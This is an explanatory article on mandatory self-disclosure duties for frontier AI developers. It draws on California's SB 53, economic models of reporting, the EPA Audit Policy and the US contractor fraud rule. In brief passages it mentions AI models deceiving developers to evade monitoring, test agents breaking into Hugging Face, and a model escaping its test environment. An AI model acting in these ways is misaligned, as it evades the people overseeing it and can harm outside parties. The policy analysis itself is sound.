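# Mandatory self-disclosure duties and early warning of AI safety failures

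## What a self-disclosure duty is and what it is meant to do

A self-disclosure duty legally requires an organisation to report its own violation, hazard or accident to an authority. Hit-and-run laws impose a version of this duty on drivers, generally making it a crime not to report an accident. Such duties are common for companies under environmental and safety law, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have extended them to developers of the most capable AI models. Lawmakers hope the duties will reveal problems sooner, but critics expect them to discourage firms from looking for problems.

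A case from early 2026 shows why the answer matters. On 24 February Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave its staff access to an early version of a new model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company's tests showed that the model could autonomously find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The public learned of the model a month later, when Fortune (2026) reviewed descriptions that the company had mistakenly left in an open data store. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and held it back from general release. Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that OpenAI was finishing a similar model.

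Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, and MeriTalk's *Anthropic Limits Release of New AI Model Over Cyber Concerns* reports the company's statement that it had discussed the model's cyber capabilities with US officials. But suppose another developer makes the same finding and would rather tell no one, because a competitor is close behind or because officials might delay the launch. The developer has found a dangerous capability, which is a model's ability to cause mass harm or give substantial help with it, whether or not anyone has used that ability. Until someone uses it, there is no visible harm, so nobody outside the firm has a reason to ask about it. Would a legal duty get the finding to someone who could act on it?

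### The six parts of a duty

Every self-disclosure duty has six parts, and duties that look alike can differ in all six. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a state law on the largest AI models, is an example.

| Part | What it settles | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Which organisations the duty binds | A frontier developer: a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations |
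| Trigger | The facts, and the degree of certainty about them, that make a report compulsory | A "critical safety incident" |
| Deadline | How long the organisation may wait | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | Which authority gets the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police |
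| Penalty for silence | What the organisation risks by not reporting | Civil penalties |
| Protection for the reporter | What the organisation gets in return for reporting | The public cannot obtain the report under the state's public-records law |

The event that triggers a reporting duty largely determines what the duty can reveal. New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same words as California (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The definition covers four kinds of incident. Three require that harm has already happened, and the fourth involves a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. A test result like Anthropic's does not by itself fit any of the four. Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report what the Act calls a "serious incident".

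A trigger also sets how sure the organisation must be before it has to report. Under clause 52.203-13 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, US government contractors must report fraud, bribery and some other offences once they have "credible evidence", which is more than an allegation but less than proof. A lower standard of evidence leads to earlier reports but also more false alarms.

California's exemption keeps a report from journalists and competitors. A use limit gives stronger protection by restricting how a report may be used against the organisation that made it. A well-known example is a voluntary US aviation scheme for individual staff. Pilots and others send reports to the space agency NASA, which removes their names, and with certain exceptions the aviation regulator may not use the reports to punish anyone.

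### Other ways of getting the information

Authorities can also encourage firms to report voluntarily by promising to reduce or waive penalties for offenders who do, a policy called leniency. Competition authorities use it against price-fixing cartels, where the first member to confess can escape punishment. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a state can set the reduced penalty to get offenders to report without weakening deterrence.

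A duty encourages disclosure by penalizing failure to report. US law on hazardous substances, for example, provides for fines or imprisonment for failing to report a release, on top of any penalty for the release itself. Many legal systems combine such duties with incentives for voluntary disclosure. The US government made disclosure compulsory for its contractors because it believed they had largely ignored the option to disclose voluntarily, according to WilmerHale's *New Rule Mandates Disclosure and Full Cooperation for Government Contractors*.

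A self-disclosure duty requires the employer itself to report, whereas whistleblowing is a report by an individual, often against the employer's wishes. The two affect each other, since a firm has less to gain from concealing a problem that its engineers might disclose.

Routine publication is also different from self-disclosure, because a launch or a set date triggers it, whether or not the company has anything alarming to report. California's law requires frontier developers with revenues above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new model. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani,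 Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, likewise treats published information, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and the reporting of adverse events as separate tools.

Finally, some laws require an organisation to report other people. The usual example is a bank that must alert the authorities to a customer's suspicious transfers. Such a report rarely incriminates the bank, so the bank's record of compliance is a poor guide to how firms behave when they must report their own conduct.

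### Wrongdoing, accidents and hazards

A self-disclosure duty can cover wrongdoing, accidents or hazards. Wrongdoing is a breach of the law, such as paying a bribe. An accident is an event that has done harm, whether or not anyone broke a rule. A hazard, such as a dangerous AI capability, could do harm but has not yet done so. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws a similar distinction between an "incident", where harm has occurred, and a "hazard", where it plausibly could.

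A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify it as a hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews reporting systems in nine US industries, classifies it as an incident. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but a legislature has to settle it because a duty limited to harmful events misses most of what goes wrong. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody.

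Most of the evidence on reporting duties comes from wrongdoing and accidents, and there are good reasons to hesitate before applying it to hazards.

Accidents have witnesses who can report them, but a test result on a company's own servers has no comparable second source. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Pilots, controllers and airport staff can all notice such a collision, and at least eleven systems take in reports. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI publicly named its agents as the cause.

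Leniency for cartel members who confess works largely because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer that alone knows about a test result has no such fear. It has usually broken no law either, so the state has no penalty to waive. It worries about delay, restrictions on release and bad publicity, which a promise of lower fines would not remove.

Firms also have far more control over whether they learn of a hazard. Managers can't miss an explosion, but they may discover a capability only if someone designs a test for it, pays for the test and runs it properly.

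The purposes differ as well. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems meant for learning from those meant for accountability, and find that few achieve both, because people who expect a fine don't report. They also describe a consensus among researchers that a firm or worker who reports a near miss should not be punished for it, but hardly anyone would extend that protection to a firm or worker who reports bribery.

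### The case for duties, in five premises

Arnold and Llerena argue for compulsory reports because AI companies understand their technology and its risks much better than governments do, and may be reluctant to disclose serious events. The reports are meant to narrow this gap in knowledge. Five things have to be true for them to do so in a given case.

1. The firm looks for the problem and finds it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists ways in which a developer could fall short here while appearing to test. It could put minimal effort into drawing out a dangerous capability, give outside testers a weaker version of the model, or leave out the relevant test altogether.

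2. The finding meets the trigger. Vague or narrow wording gives firms room to decide that it does not. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that told federal investigators that the faults in question had nothing to do with safety, though one of them later recalled vehicles for the same faults. They also describe state data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had taken the encryption key too.

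3. Reporting costs the firm less than silence. The cost of silence depends on the penalty and on the chance that someone finds out. The cost of reporting includes whatever the authority, and the firm's customers and competitors, may do next.

4. The facts reach the authority, and the firm withholds nothing that matters. A report can satisfy the law and still convey little. California asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use of the model was involved.

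5. The authority can act in time. It needs people who understand the report and powers that fit the problem. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports sit in a state agency with limited authority, society pays for the reporting and gets little of the benefit. Understanding may be the harder part: *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper that favours compulsory reporting, concedes that nobody can easily translate a model's test scores into a level of risk.

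Legal privilege can limit what authorities learn through a disclosure duty. It is the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers, and some material prepared for litigation, from authorities and opponents. It protects the communications but not the underlying facts. A company might therefore have to report that a model escaped its test environment, yet be able to withhold what its engineers told its lawyers about how that happened.

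A self-disclosure duty should be judged by whether it gets problems reported to an authority before serious harm occurs and before outsiders find them. The number of reports is a poor measure of this. When the US contractor rule was new, the law firm Jackson Kelly's *Government Contractors to Face Tough New Mandatory Disclosure Requirements* relayed the concern that only responsible companies, which would have come forward anyway, would comply, and that others might overwhelm inspectors with trivial reports out of fear. In both cases, the count could seem satisfactory while serious cases stayed hidden.

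### The rival prediction

Critics predict that a firm under a disclosure duty will investigate less, involve lawyers more and write less down. These predictions follow from the fact that the duty depends on what the firm knows. California's 15 days run from the moment a developer discovers an incident, and a contractor's obligation begins with credible evidence, so skipping a test avoids a result that could trigger the duty. If the firm does investigate, it can put lawyers in charge and later claim privilege over much of what they collect. Engineers who realise that a memo could establish the date of discovery may prefer to discuss the problem in person. Heavier penalties for silence give a firm that already knows of a problem more reason to report it, but they also make it riskier to find one.

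*The Closing Window* argues for disclosure by warning that, without visibility into AI development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. On the other side, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that a duty to disclose can be "self-defeating" if it discourages so much research into product risks that firms have little to disclose.

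The two sides disagree less than it seems. Polinsky and Shavell consider compulsory disclosure obviously better for information firms already hold. Their objection would disappear if the state could also regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. Their example is the US bicycle standard, which requires makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for anyone heavier. Arnold and Llerena accept that a company has reason to skip or weaken its risk assessments if only an assessment can trigger a report and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments. Polinsky and Shavell also model disclosure to consumers, where bad news reduces the firm's sales. A confidential report to an agency might hurt the firm much less, and so discourage less testing.

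An AI firm's own incentive to look for a dangerous capability probably depends on the capability. Developers measure how well their models write and repair software because customers pay for it, and a model that is good at repairing security flaws is likely to be good at finding them, so a company could hardly avoid learning what Anthropic learned in early 2026. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon brings in far less business, and a firm that preferred not to know could drop those tests without its customers noticing.

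## When a firm gains by reporting, and when it gains by not looking

A firm under a disclosure duty chooses how hard to look for problems and whether to report those it finds. A duty that makes a firm more likely to report problems can also make it less likely to look for them.

### The decision to report

Kaplow and Shavell start with a person who has done something harmful. The person can confess and pay a reduced penalty, or stay silent and risk the full one. Confessing is the better choice if the reduced penalty is no larger than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The same reasoning applies to a firm with a duty to report, except that the full penalty now has two parts. The firm gains by reporting when

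R < p(F + s)

R is what a report costs the firm, and p is the chance that the authority finds the problem if the firm stays silent. F is the penalty for the problem itself, and s is the extra penalty for not reporting it. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the cost of reporting is a fine, which the state can set at any level. In practice, a report can also bring delays, lawsuits and lost customers, which the state only partly controls.

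Suppose F is 100, s is 50 and p is 0.2. Silence then costs the firm 0.2 × 150, or 30 on average, so a firm whose report would cost 40 stays silent. If more inspections raise p to 0.5, silence costs 75 and the same firm reports. The firm would also report with p still at 0.2 if a use limit cut the cost of reporting from 40 to 25.

The penalty for silence has little effect when p is small, because the firm pays it only if someone finds out. In the example, silence would have an expected cost of 20 without a duty to report, and a penalty of 50 adds only 10. To get the firm whose report costs 40 to come forward, the state would have to raise the penalty from 50 to just over 100. If p were 0.02, the penalty would have to exceed 1,900, which is 19 times the penalty for the problem itself. Kaplow and Shavell assume that no penalty can exceed some maximum, such as everything the offender owns, and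 a legislature may well set a much lower maximum.

Mistakes by inspectors weaken the threat further. If they overlook half of the problems, an inspection rate of 0.2 works like a rate of 0.1, and silence costs the firm 15. An inspector with full access to an AI model could still miss a dangerous capability by running the wrong tests.

Confessions save the state money by reducing the number of inspections. Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms have broken a rule and an authority inspects one firm in five. Without confessions, it inspects 200 firms. If it sets the reduced penalty for confessing so that all 300 offenders confess, it inspects a fifth of the other 700, or 140. Each offender pays what it would have paid on average without confessing, so breaking the rule is no more attractive than before. The authority can't stop inspecting the 700, even though all are innocent, because the next offender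 would then have no reason to confess. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), a study of a US environmental scheme, also concludes that self-reporting reduces the cost of inspections without eliminating it.

Self-reporting also has costs. Malik (1993), who modelled polluting firms independently of Kaplow and Shavell, pointed out that an authority that relies on self-reports inspects less often but has to penalise more often, because every firm that reports must pay something. Kaplow and Shavell add the expense of handling reports and collecting payments, and conclude that it may not be worth asking people to report minor violations.

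Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, describes another benefit of self-reporting, one closer to the purpose of an early warning. A firm that reports a spill always cleans it up, but a firm that hides one does so only if caught. With a detection rate of 0.2, four in five hidden spills would not be cleaned up.

The inequality leaves out time. A firm can stay silent while p is 0.2, then report when a journalist starts asking questions and p jumps to 0.5, so the authority gets the report late. Kaplow and Shavell suggest giving a large reduction to people who confess when the police have little evidence and a small one to people who wait. With a full penalty of 150, the confessor should pay 30 if p is 0.2 and 75 if p is 0.5. Leniency for cartels also rewards speed.

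Kaplow and Shavell offer three explanations for why so many offenders still stay silent. The reduction may be too small. Some people underestimate the risk of punishment or don't realise they have broken a rule. Others know from their own circumstances that nobody is likely to catch them. The last explanation fits a firm that alone holds a worrying test result, since it can judge p much better than the authority.

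### The decision to look

All of this assumes that the firm knows about its problem. Suppose instead that the firm has a problem but has never tested for it. The authority may still find the problem and impose F, but it normally can't punish the firm for failing to report something the firm didn't know. The firm's expected penalty is therefore pF, which is 20 in the example.

A firm that knows about a failure will report it or stay silent, whichever costs less. The table compares the two situations, with F = 100 and s = 50 in both.

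| | Report costs 40, p = 0.2 | Report costs 25, p = 0.2 | Report costs 40, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of silence | 30 | 30 | 75 |
| Choice of a firm that knows | Silence | Report | Report |
| Cost of knowing | 30 | 25 | 40 |
| Cost of not knowing | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Does the firm gain by looking? | No | No | Yes |

The middle column is the difficult case for anyone designing a duty. With the use limit, a firm that knows of a problem will report it, but would still rather not have known. The firm gains from knowing only when a report costs it less than 20.

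The size of the penalty for silence doesn't affect that threshold, but the penalty is the reason that knowing about a problem can cost a firm more than ignorance. Without a duty to report, a firm that found the problem could keep quiet at a cost of 20, the same as if it had never looked. A heavier penalty can widen the gap. If the state raises the penalty s from 50 to 200, silence costs 60, so the firm whose report costs 40 now reports. But knowing now costs this firm 40 instead of 30. The gap between knowing and ignorance doubles from 10 to 20, which gives the firm more reason to avoid finding out, as the critics predict.

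How much this discourages testing depends on how likely the firm thinks it is to find a problem. If a test has a one in ten chance of revealing a problem, and knowing about the problem would cost the firm an extra 10, the firm expects to lose only 1 by testing, plus the price of the test. A fairly small benefit would outweigh that. When the firm already suspects what it will find, the expected loss is close to the full 10, and this is also when a test would be most useful to the authority.

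Being able to fix the problem is one such benefit. In the middle column, knowing about the problem costs the firm 5 more than not knowing. If early repair would save the firm more than 5 by preventing an accident or a lawsuit, the firm gains by looking, provided the test is cheap enough.

The result is worse for lawful hazards. If a developer finds a dangerous capability in its model, F may be zero. Ignorance would then cost nothing, and silence would cost 0.2 × 50, or 10, which is less than the 25 for even a protected report. No use limit can push the cost of a report below zero, so gentler treatment of reporters alone could never make this firm want to look. F is probably above zero in practice, because a developer could face lawsuits if its model later caused harm, but this affects its choice only if it expects someone to trace the harm to the model.

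### Companies that police their own staff

Looking can also raise p, the chance of discovery, because an investigation produces files and employees learn things they may later tell others. If a test raises p from 0.2 to 0.35, the expected cost of silence rises from 30 to 52.5, and the firm whose report costs 40 now reports. But the firm can foresee this before it tests, and it can keep its expected cost at 20 by not testing.

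The law often holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit at work, partly to make the company police them. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen showed that this liability can instead discourage policing, because policing deters some crimes but makes prosecutors more likely to learn about the rest. Suppose a company's employees commit ten offences a year, prosecutors discover 20% of them, and each discovery costs the company 100. The company expects to pay 200 a year. If better policing cuts the offences to eight but raises the discovery rate to 30%, the company expects to pay 240, even though its employees commit fewer crimes.

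Arlen and Reinier Kraakman took this further in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). They argue that a single penalty can't serve every purpose, and favour layered penalties. A company would pay something for any offence, and more if it had failed to monitor its staff, investigate or report. In the table above, an extra penalty of 60 for not monitoring would raise the cost of ignorance to 0.2 × 160, or 32, which is more than the cost of knowing in either of the first two columns. The firm would then gain by looking, provided the test cost less than the difference.

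However, the authority must be able to tell whether the firm looked properly. If it can't observe effort directly, it can rely on signs of effort, such as whether the firm disclosed the problem itself, how the authority learned of the problem and what the firm did to correct it. These signs are imperfect, because a careful firm can miss a problem and a careless firm can find one by chance.

The people inside a company may also have different incentives from the company itself. An engineer who finds a problem may fear dismissal more than the company fears a fine, and a manager may expect to leave before anyone discovers it. Angelucci and Han, who study how employers monitor staff and report misconduct, note that schemes that reward companies for reporting often also protect the employees involved. Schemes designed for employees who report are rare.

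### Disclosure to customers

A disclosure duty can discourage testing even without fines. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) study firms that must tell customers what they know about product risks.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or risky. Buyers would pay 100 if they knew it was safe, 60 if they knew it was risky, and 80 if nobody knew. If a firm must disclose its test results, it will sell at either 100 or 60 after testing. The average is 80, the same as it would get without testing, so the money spent on the test is wasted. If the firm can hide bad results, it still sells at 100 after a good one. After a bad one it stays silent, and buyers might pay 70 because they cannot tell it apart from firms that never tested. The average is then 85, so being able to hide bad results makes a test worth running if it costs less than 5.

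Firms can test more than is good for society. Shavell argued in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) that sellers who may hide what they learn tend to collect too much information, because part of their gain comes at buyers' expense. If a duty to disclose stopped only that excess testing, there would be no reason to object. But it could also discourage needed testing where a product can hurt strangers, as a model that helped someone build a weapon could. The price doesn't reflect the strangers' safety, so the firm already has too little reason to test.

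The example also leaves out what buyers can do with the information. If they could use the risky product more safely once they knew of the fault, they might pay 70 for it instead of 60, and testing would be profitable even under compulsory disclosure.

### When ignorance stops paying

The argument that firms gain by not looking rests on several assumptions, and each of them fails in some industries.

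It assumes that the test has no other use. A firm that earns money from what a test measures will run it anyway. In the first column of the table, 15 of extra profit from the test would more than cover the 10 that knowledge costs. AI developers test how well their models write software for this reason. A commercial test may still miss the hazard, since it measures what ordinary customers get from the model and may not show what a determined attacker could get.

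It also assumes that the firm can avoid learning. Managers can cancel a study, but the firm also discovers problems through customer complaints, routine maintenance and engineers working on something else. A disclosure duty has its full effect on these discoveries because the firm can't avoid them.

The example also assumes that the law excuses ignorance, but some laws hold a firm responsible for what it should have known as well as what it knew. If the penalty for silence also applies to a firm that failed to look, that firm loses 30 in the example, the same as a firm that knows and says nothing. A law can go further and require testing, as some proposals for AI would, although the authority then has to judge whether the tests were good enough.

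Finally, the firm in the example cares only about its average loss. Many firms would rather pay 40 for certain than take a one in five chance of losing 150, particularly if losing 150 would ruin them. Such a firm sometimes reports when the inequality predicts silence. It may also look for problems because it dislikes uncertainty.

These exceptions are too broad for the model to settle the question for any particular industry. But if the model is right, reports should increase when discovery becomes more likely or reporting becomes less damaging to the firm. Serious problems, which are the most damaging to admit, should be scarcer among the reports than minor ones.

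### The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy

The Audit Policy, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1995, makes a partial test possible. It encourages companies to check their own compliance with environmental law and disclose the violations they find. *Big field, small potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) explains that companies can audit themselves more cheaply and effectively than regulators can, but hesitate for fear that what they find will count against them, a fear the policy tries to remove.

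To get the full benefit, a company must discover the violation through an audit or a compliance system and tell the agency in writing within 21 days. It must correct the violation, usually within 60 days, and take steps to prevent a repeat. It must also report the violation before the agency or an outsider would probably have found it. The agency then waives the punitive part of the fine, though it may still collect what the company saved by breaking the rule. The agency also gives a loose assurance that it will not refer the case for criminal prosecution.

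In the model's terms, the policy lowers the penalty for firms that report, rewards them for looking for problems and favours early reports over late ones. It adds no new penalty for silence, so its record can provide evidence of how firms respond to leniency and the risk of discovery, but not of how they respond to heavier penalties for failing to report.

Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short think the main reason was fear of getting caught. In an earlier study, they found that facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or enforcement action, or when the EPA had singled them out in a campaign. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2007) describes one such campaign, in which the agency wrote to small steel mills offering them a chance to comply before it and the states stepped up inspections. A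 letter like that raises p and limits how long reporting stays cheap. Toffel and Short also cite Stretesky and Gabriel (2005), who found that companies in heavily inspected industries and regions were more likely to disclose violations of the Clean Air Act than to have regulators uncover them.

However, another comparison of companies that disclosed violations with companies the EPA had caught found no sign that inspections or enforcement made disclosure more likely. That method could easily miss an effect, because companies the agency caught had often been inspected too. On balance, the studies support the model's prediction that the risk of discovery leads companies to report. They also suggest that much of the disclosure followed pressure from the regulator, and that leniency alone would have produced less.

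#### Did the disclosers improve?

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) asked whether facilities that disclosed went on to behave better. Good firms may be more likely to disclose, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Toffel and Short therefore matched each discloser with facilities in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. They followed the resulting 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed, from two years before the disclosure to five years after it.

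The study measured performance by "one-time releases", which are escapes of toxic chemicals outside normal operations, such as when a tank ruptures. Only some of the facilities had to report these releases. At those facilities, the number of releases fell by 20% after disclosure relative to the matched facilities, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7.

Inspections fell too, by 17%, although the EPA had never promised this. Its staff disagreed about what a disclosure suggested about a company. One inspector told the researchers that it would make the company seem less suspicious. Another expected a company that had made one mistake to be making others.

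The averages combine different results for facilities with clean records and the rest. Among facilities with no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before, releases fell by 23% and so did inspections. Among facilities with worse records, releases fell by 7%, which could easily be due to chance, and inspections did not change detectably. So the policy may have helped good firms improve while doing little for the firms that worried regulators most. However, the difference in releases between the two groups was only borderline statistically significant, so the true difference may be smaller.

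There are two reasons for caution about the main result. Facilities report their own releases, so some of the fall could reflect less complete reporting. Matching facilities on past records also can't account for a recent change in attitude. A new manager who takes safety seriously might both disclose old violations and repair the tanks, in which case the disclosure didn't cause the fall. However, Toffel and Short found that disclosers and non-disclosers had followed similar trends beforehand.

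The published article, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), similarly concludes that disclosers improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Compliance is the weaker measure, because inspectors have fewer chances to record violations at a facility they inspect less often, so its record can improve without any change in its behaviour. Accidental releases don't depend on inspectors in the same way.

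Studies of other pollutants and industries have found mixed results. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, found signs that the federal policy and similar state policies had improved compliance among facilities that handle hazardous waste. But auditing had no significant long-run effect on compliance among hazardous-waste producers in Michigan. In a study of 178 chemical plants, those that used the Audit Policy had much the same trend in toxic emissions afterwards as those that did not, and formal enforcement was the best predictor of lower emissions. It is therefore plausible that disclosure leads to better behaviour at well-run facilities, but this is unproven for other facilities.

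#### Small potatoes

The number of disclosures doesn't show how important they are. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, so they questioned the EPA's claim that its disclosure policy was a success. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) is an earlier version of the study.

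The EPA came to a similar view. The Society of Environmental Journalists reported that in August 2008 the agency announced two initiatives to attract disclosures of violations that were causing real health and environmental problems. The EPA said many earlier disclosures had concerned minor paperwork. Some, however, involved serious violations and ended in fines of several million dollars.

This pattern comes partly from the policy's rules. They exclude violations that caused serious harm or may have posed an imminent and substantial danger, so the worst cases could never appear among the disclosures. Inspectors look for serious violations, and the cases they bring are probably worse than the average violation. Disclosures could therefore look trivial beside those cases even if they matched the true mix of violations fairly well.

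Even so, the pattern fits the model's prediction. A company loses very little by admitting to a missing form once the agency waives the fine. But if it admits to an illegal discharge, it can face lawsuits, a cleanup bill and the loss of whatever it saved by not complying, and the policy protects it from none of these. Toffel and Short give a similar summary of Pfaff and Sanchirico's explanation, which is that the policy was a bad deal for serious violations.

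Another explanation is that companies audited their paperwork but not their pipes. This would be the disincentive to look, which is much harder to detect. The EPA's files record the violations that companies disclosed and those that inspectors caught, but not the audits that companies decided against. The disclosures alone therefore don't show whether a firm hid a serious violation or deliberately avoided finding it.

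Minor disclosures could do some harm if companies used them to keep inspectors away. A company might report that it filed a form late, gain a reputation for honesty and face fewer visits to a plant with more serious problems. Toffel and Short's results suggest that this didn't usually happen. Inspectors visited less often only at facilities with clean records, and accidental releases at those facilities went down.

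## The US contractor disclosure rule and its record

The EPA's policy rewarded companies for reporting but added no penalty for not doing so. The US government has tried both approaches with its own suppliers. In 1986 the Department of Defense began inviting contractors to report fraud in their contracts. Since December 2008, any federal contractor has risked losing government business if its managers knowingly fail to report such fraud.

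### From invitation to duty

A presidential commission on defence management concluded in February 1986 that contractors had a legal and moral obligation to disclose misconduct they found in their own companies. The Defense Department set up its Voluntary Disclosure Program that July. *The Federal Acquisition Regulation Mandatory Disclosure Rule Program* (Miller, 2012) gives that program's history. Brian Miller was then inspector general, the official in charge of investigating fraud, at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies.

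A contractor joined the programme by telling the Defense Department's inspector general about possible fraud. The inspector general rejected reports that contained too little information to be useful, or that a contractor made because it expected the government to find the problem anyway. Officials then checked whether any agency already knew about the problem, and the contractor signed an agreement to cooperate. In exchange, it could investigate before federal investigators began. Prosecutors considered how promptly and fully it had cooperated when deciding whether to bring charges, and under later sentencing guidelines a prompt report could reduce its fine.

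Contractors made 58 reports in one year soon after the programme started, but by December 2008 the number had fallen to fewer than ten a year.

The preamble to the 2008 rule, in the Federal Register (2008), records a disagreement between contractors and officials about the reason for the decline. Contractors suggested that the Defense Department had lost interest in the programme, that it took too long to process reports, and that nothing stopped the government from using a report against the company that made it. They also suggested that better internal controls had reduced violations, and that companies now took problems to contracting officers, the officials who manage individual contracts. The two councils of procurement officials that wrote the rule replied that nobody disputed how little contractors used the programme, and that nobody had offered specific evidence of such informal reports.

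One inspector general's office told the councils that contractors had not reported the vast majority of the contractor crimes it investigated. This is more useful than the falling count, but it doesn't show that the contractors knew about those crimes. A commenter who opposed the rule wanted the Justice Department to show that senior managers had known of violations and decided to hide them. The request was fair, because a duty to disclose does little about fraud that a company hasn't noticed. The councils answered only that prosecutors were still bringing significant numbers of cases that nobody had self-disclosed.

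#### The spy-satellite agency's clause

The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates US spy satellites, had already made disclosure mandatory. Its inspector general found that voluntary reports were rare, so in 2004 the office drafted a clause requiring its contractors to report "possible violations" of federal law connected with their contracts. In 2006 the office reported that the new approach had exposed fraud it would never have found by waiting for complaints. Its inspector general later told the councils that reports were arriving more often and earlier.

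Some commenters doubted this. Contractors had complained that the inspector general used the clause to investigate trivial matters, such as employees who left work early but claimed the full day. Others thought an intelligence agency was a poor model for ordinary purchasing. When one commenter asked for empirical evidence that a disclosure duty would work, the councils cited the testimony about this clause and a new Act of Congress. The testimony addresses early disclosure directly, but it came from the office that had designed the clause, and the councils published no figures with it.

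#### The 2008 rule

In October 2006 the Justice Department formed a task force on procurement fraud, with Miller as vice-chair. A committee he helped lead proposed making disclosure mandatory, so he wrote his later account of the rule as an informed supporter. The department formally requested the change in May 2007.

The first draft exempted contracts performed overseas and purchases of commercial products. In June 2008, after a public outcry over the overseas exemption, Congress passed the Close the Contractor Fraud Loophole Act, which ordered the councils to cover both. The final rule took effect on 12 December 2008.

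The rule's supporters thought a duty to disclose would give employees who wanted to report fraud more leverage over colleagues who wanted to protect the firm. They thought it would also protect the company, since critics could attack or even sue it for volunteering damaging information but could hardly do so for obeying a requirement. The Justice Department added that banks and healthcare providers already had similar duties.

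Seventeen commenters opposed the duty and preferred voluntary disclosure. Some predicted that employees would stop telling their managers about problems if managers had to tell the government. Another argued that a company might still expect to do better by staying silent, which corresponds to the reporting inequality when the chance of discovery is low. The councils replied that the existing rewards would remain, because officials would still count a compulsory disclosure in a contractor's favour.

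### What contractors must report

The rule has two main parts. One is a contract clause, Federal Acquisition Regulation 52.203-13. The other makes failure to disclose a ground for suspension or debarment, which exclude a company from new government contracts. Suspension lasts while the government investigates, and debarment generally lasts up to three years.

| | Contract clause | Suspension and debarment ground |
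|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Holders of contracts and subcontracts worth more than $7.5 million and lasting more than 120 days | Any federal contractor |
| What they must report | Fraud, conflicts of interest, bribery and illegal gratuities under federal criminal law; violations of the civil False Claims Act | The same, plus significant overpayments |
| Trigger | The contractor has credible evidence | A senior manager knows of credible evidence |
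| Recipient | The agency's inspector general, in writing, with a copy to the contracting officer | The government |
| Deadline | "Timely" | "Timely" |
| How long the duty lasts | At least three years after final payment, for contractors that must run an internal control system | Three years after final payment |

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Contractor Disclosure Program* gives the current threshold as $7.5 million, up from $5 million in 2008. The clause covers violations by the contractor's managers, employees, agents and subcontractors. An illegal gratuity is a gift to an official because of an official act, even if nobody agreed to an exchange. The civil False Claims Act makes a company liable for knowingly charging the government money it doesn't owe.

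An early draft of the rule covered every federal crime committed in connection with a contract. Commenters asked whether contractors would have to report an employee who broke a traffic law on federal land, and the councils narrowed the list of crimes. They also limited debarment to overpayments that are "significant", which depends on the circumstances as well as the amount, and excluded interim financing payments because companies often base these on estimates. Separate payment clauses already required contractors to tell the contracting officer about any overpayment and return the money, but the threat of debarment was new.

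The government promises to keep a report confidential if the contractor marks it confidential, and to warn the contractor before releasing it under freedom-of-information law. It may still pass the report to other agencies, including prosecutors, and the rule does not limit how the government uses it. The rule leaves legal privilege intact.

#### A duty to look as well as to report

One government commenter wanted the councils to extend the rule to managers who "should have known" about a violation. The councils refused, and wrote that principals (the rule's term for senior managers, owners and directors) have to disclose only what they know. On its own, this would give a company a reason to avoid learning about violations, as described in the previous section.

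The clause counters this by requiring every contractor it covers to exercise due diligence to detect criminal conduct. Larger contractors must also monitor and audit their business for crime, run a hotline that allows anonymous or confidential reports, and discipline staff who fail to take reasonable steps to detect misconduct. The councils also wanted agencies to read "principal" broadly enough to include compliance officers and heads of internal audit, who are often the first managers to hear of a problem.

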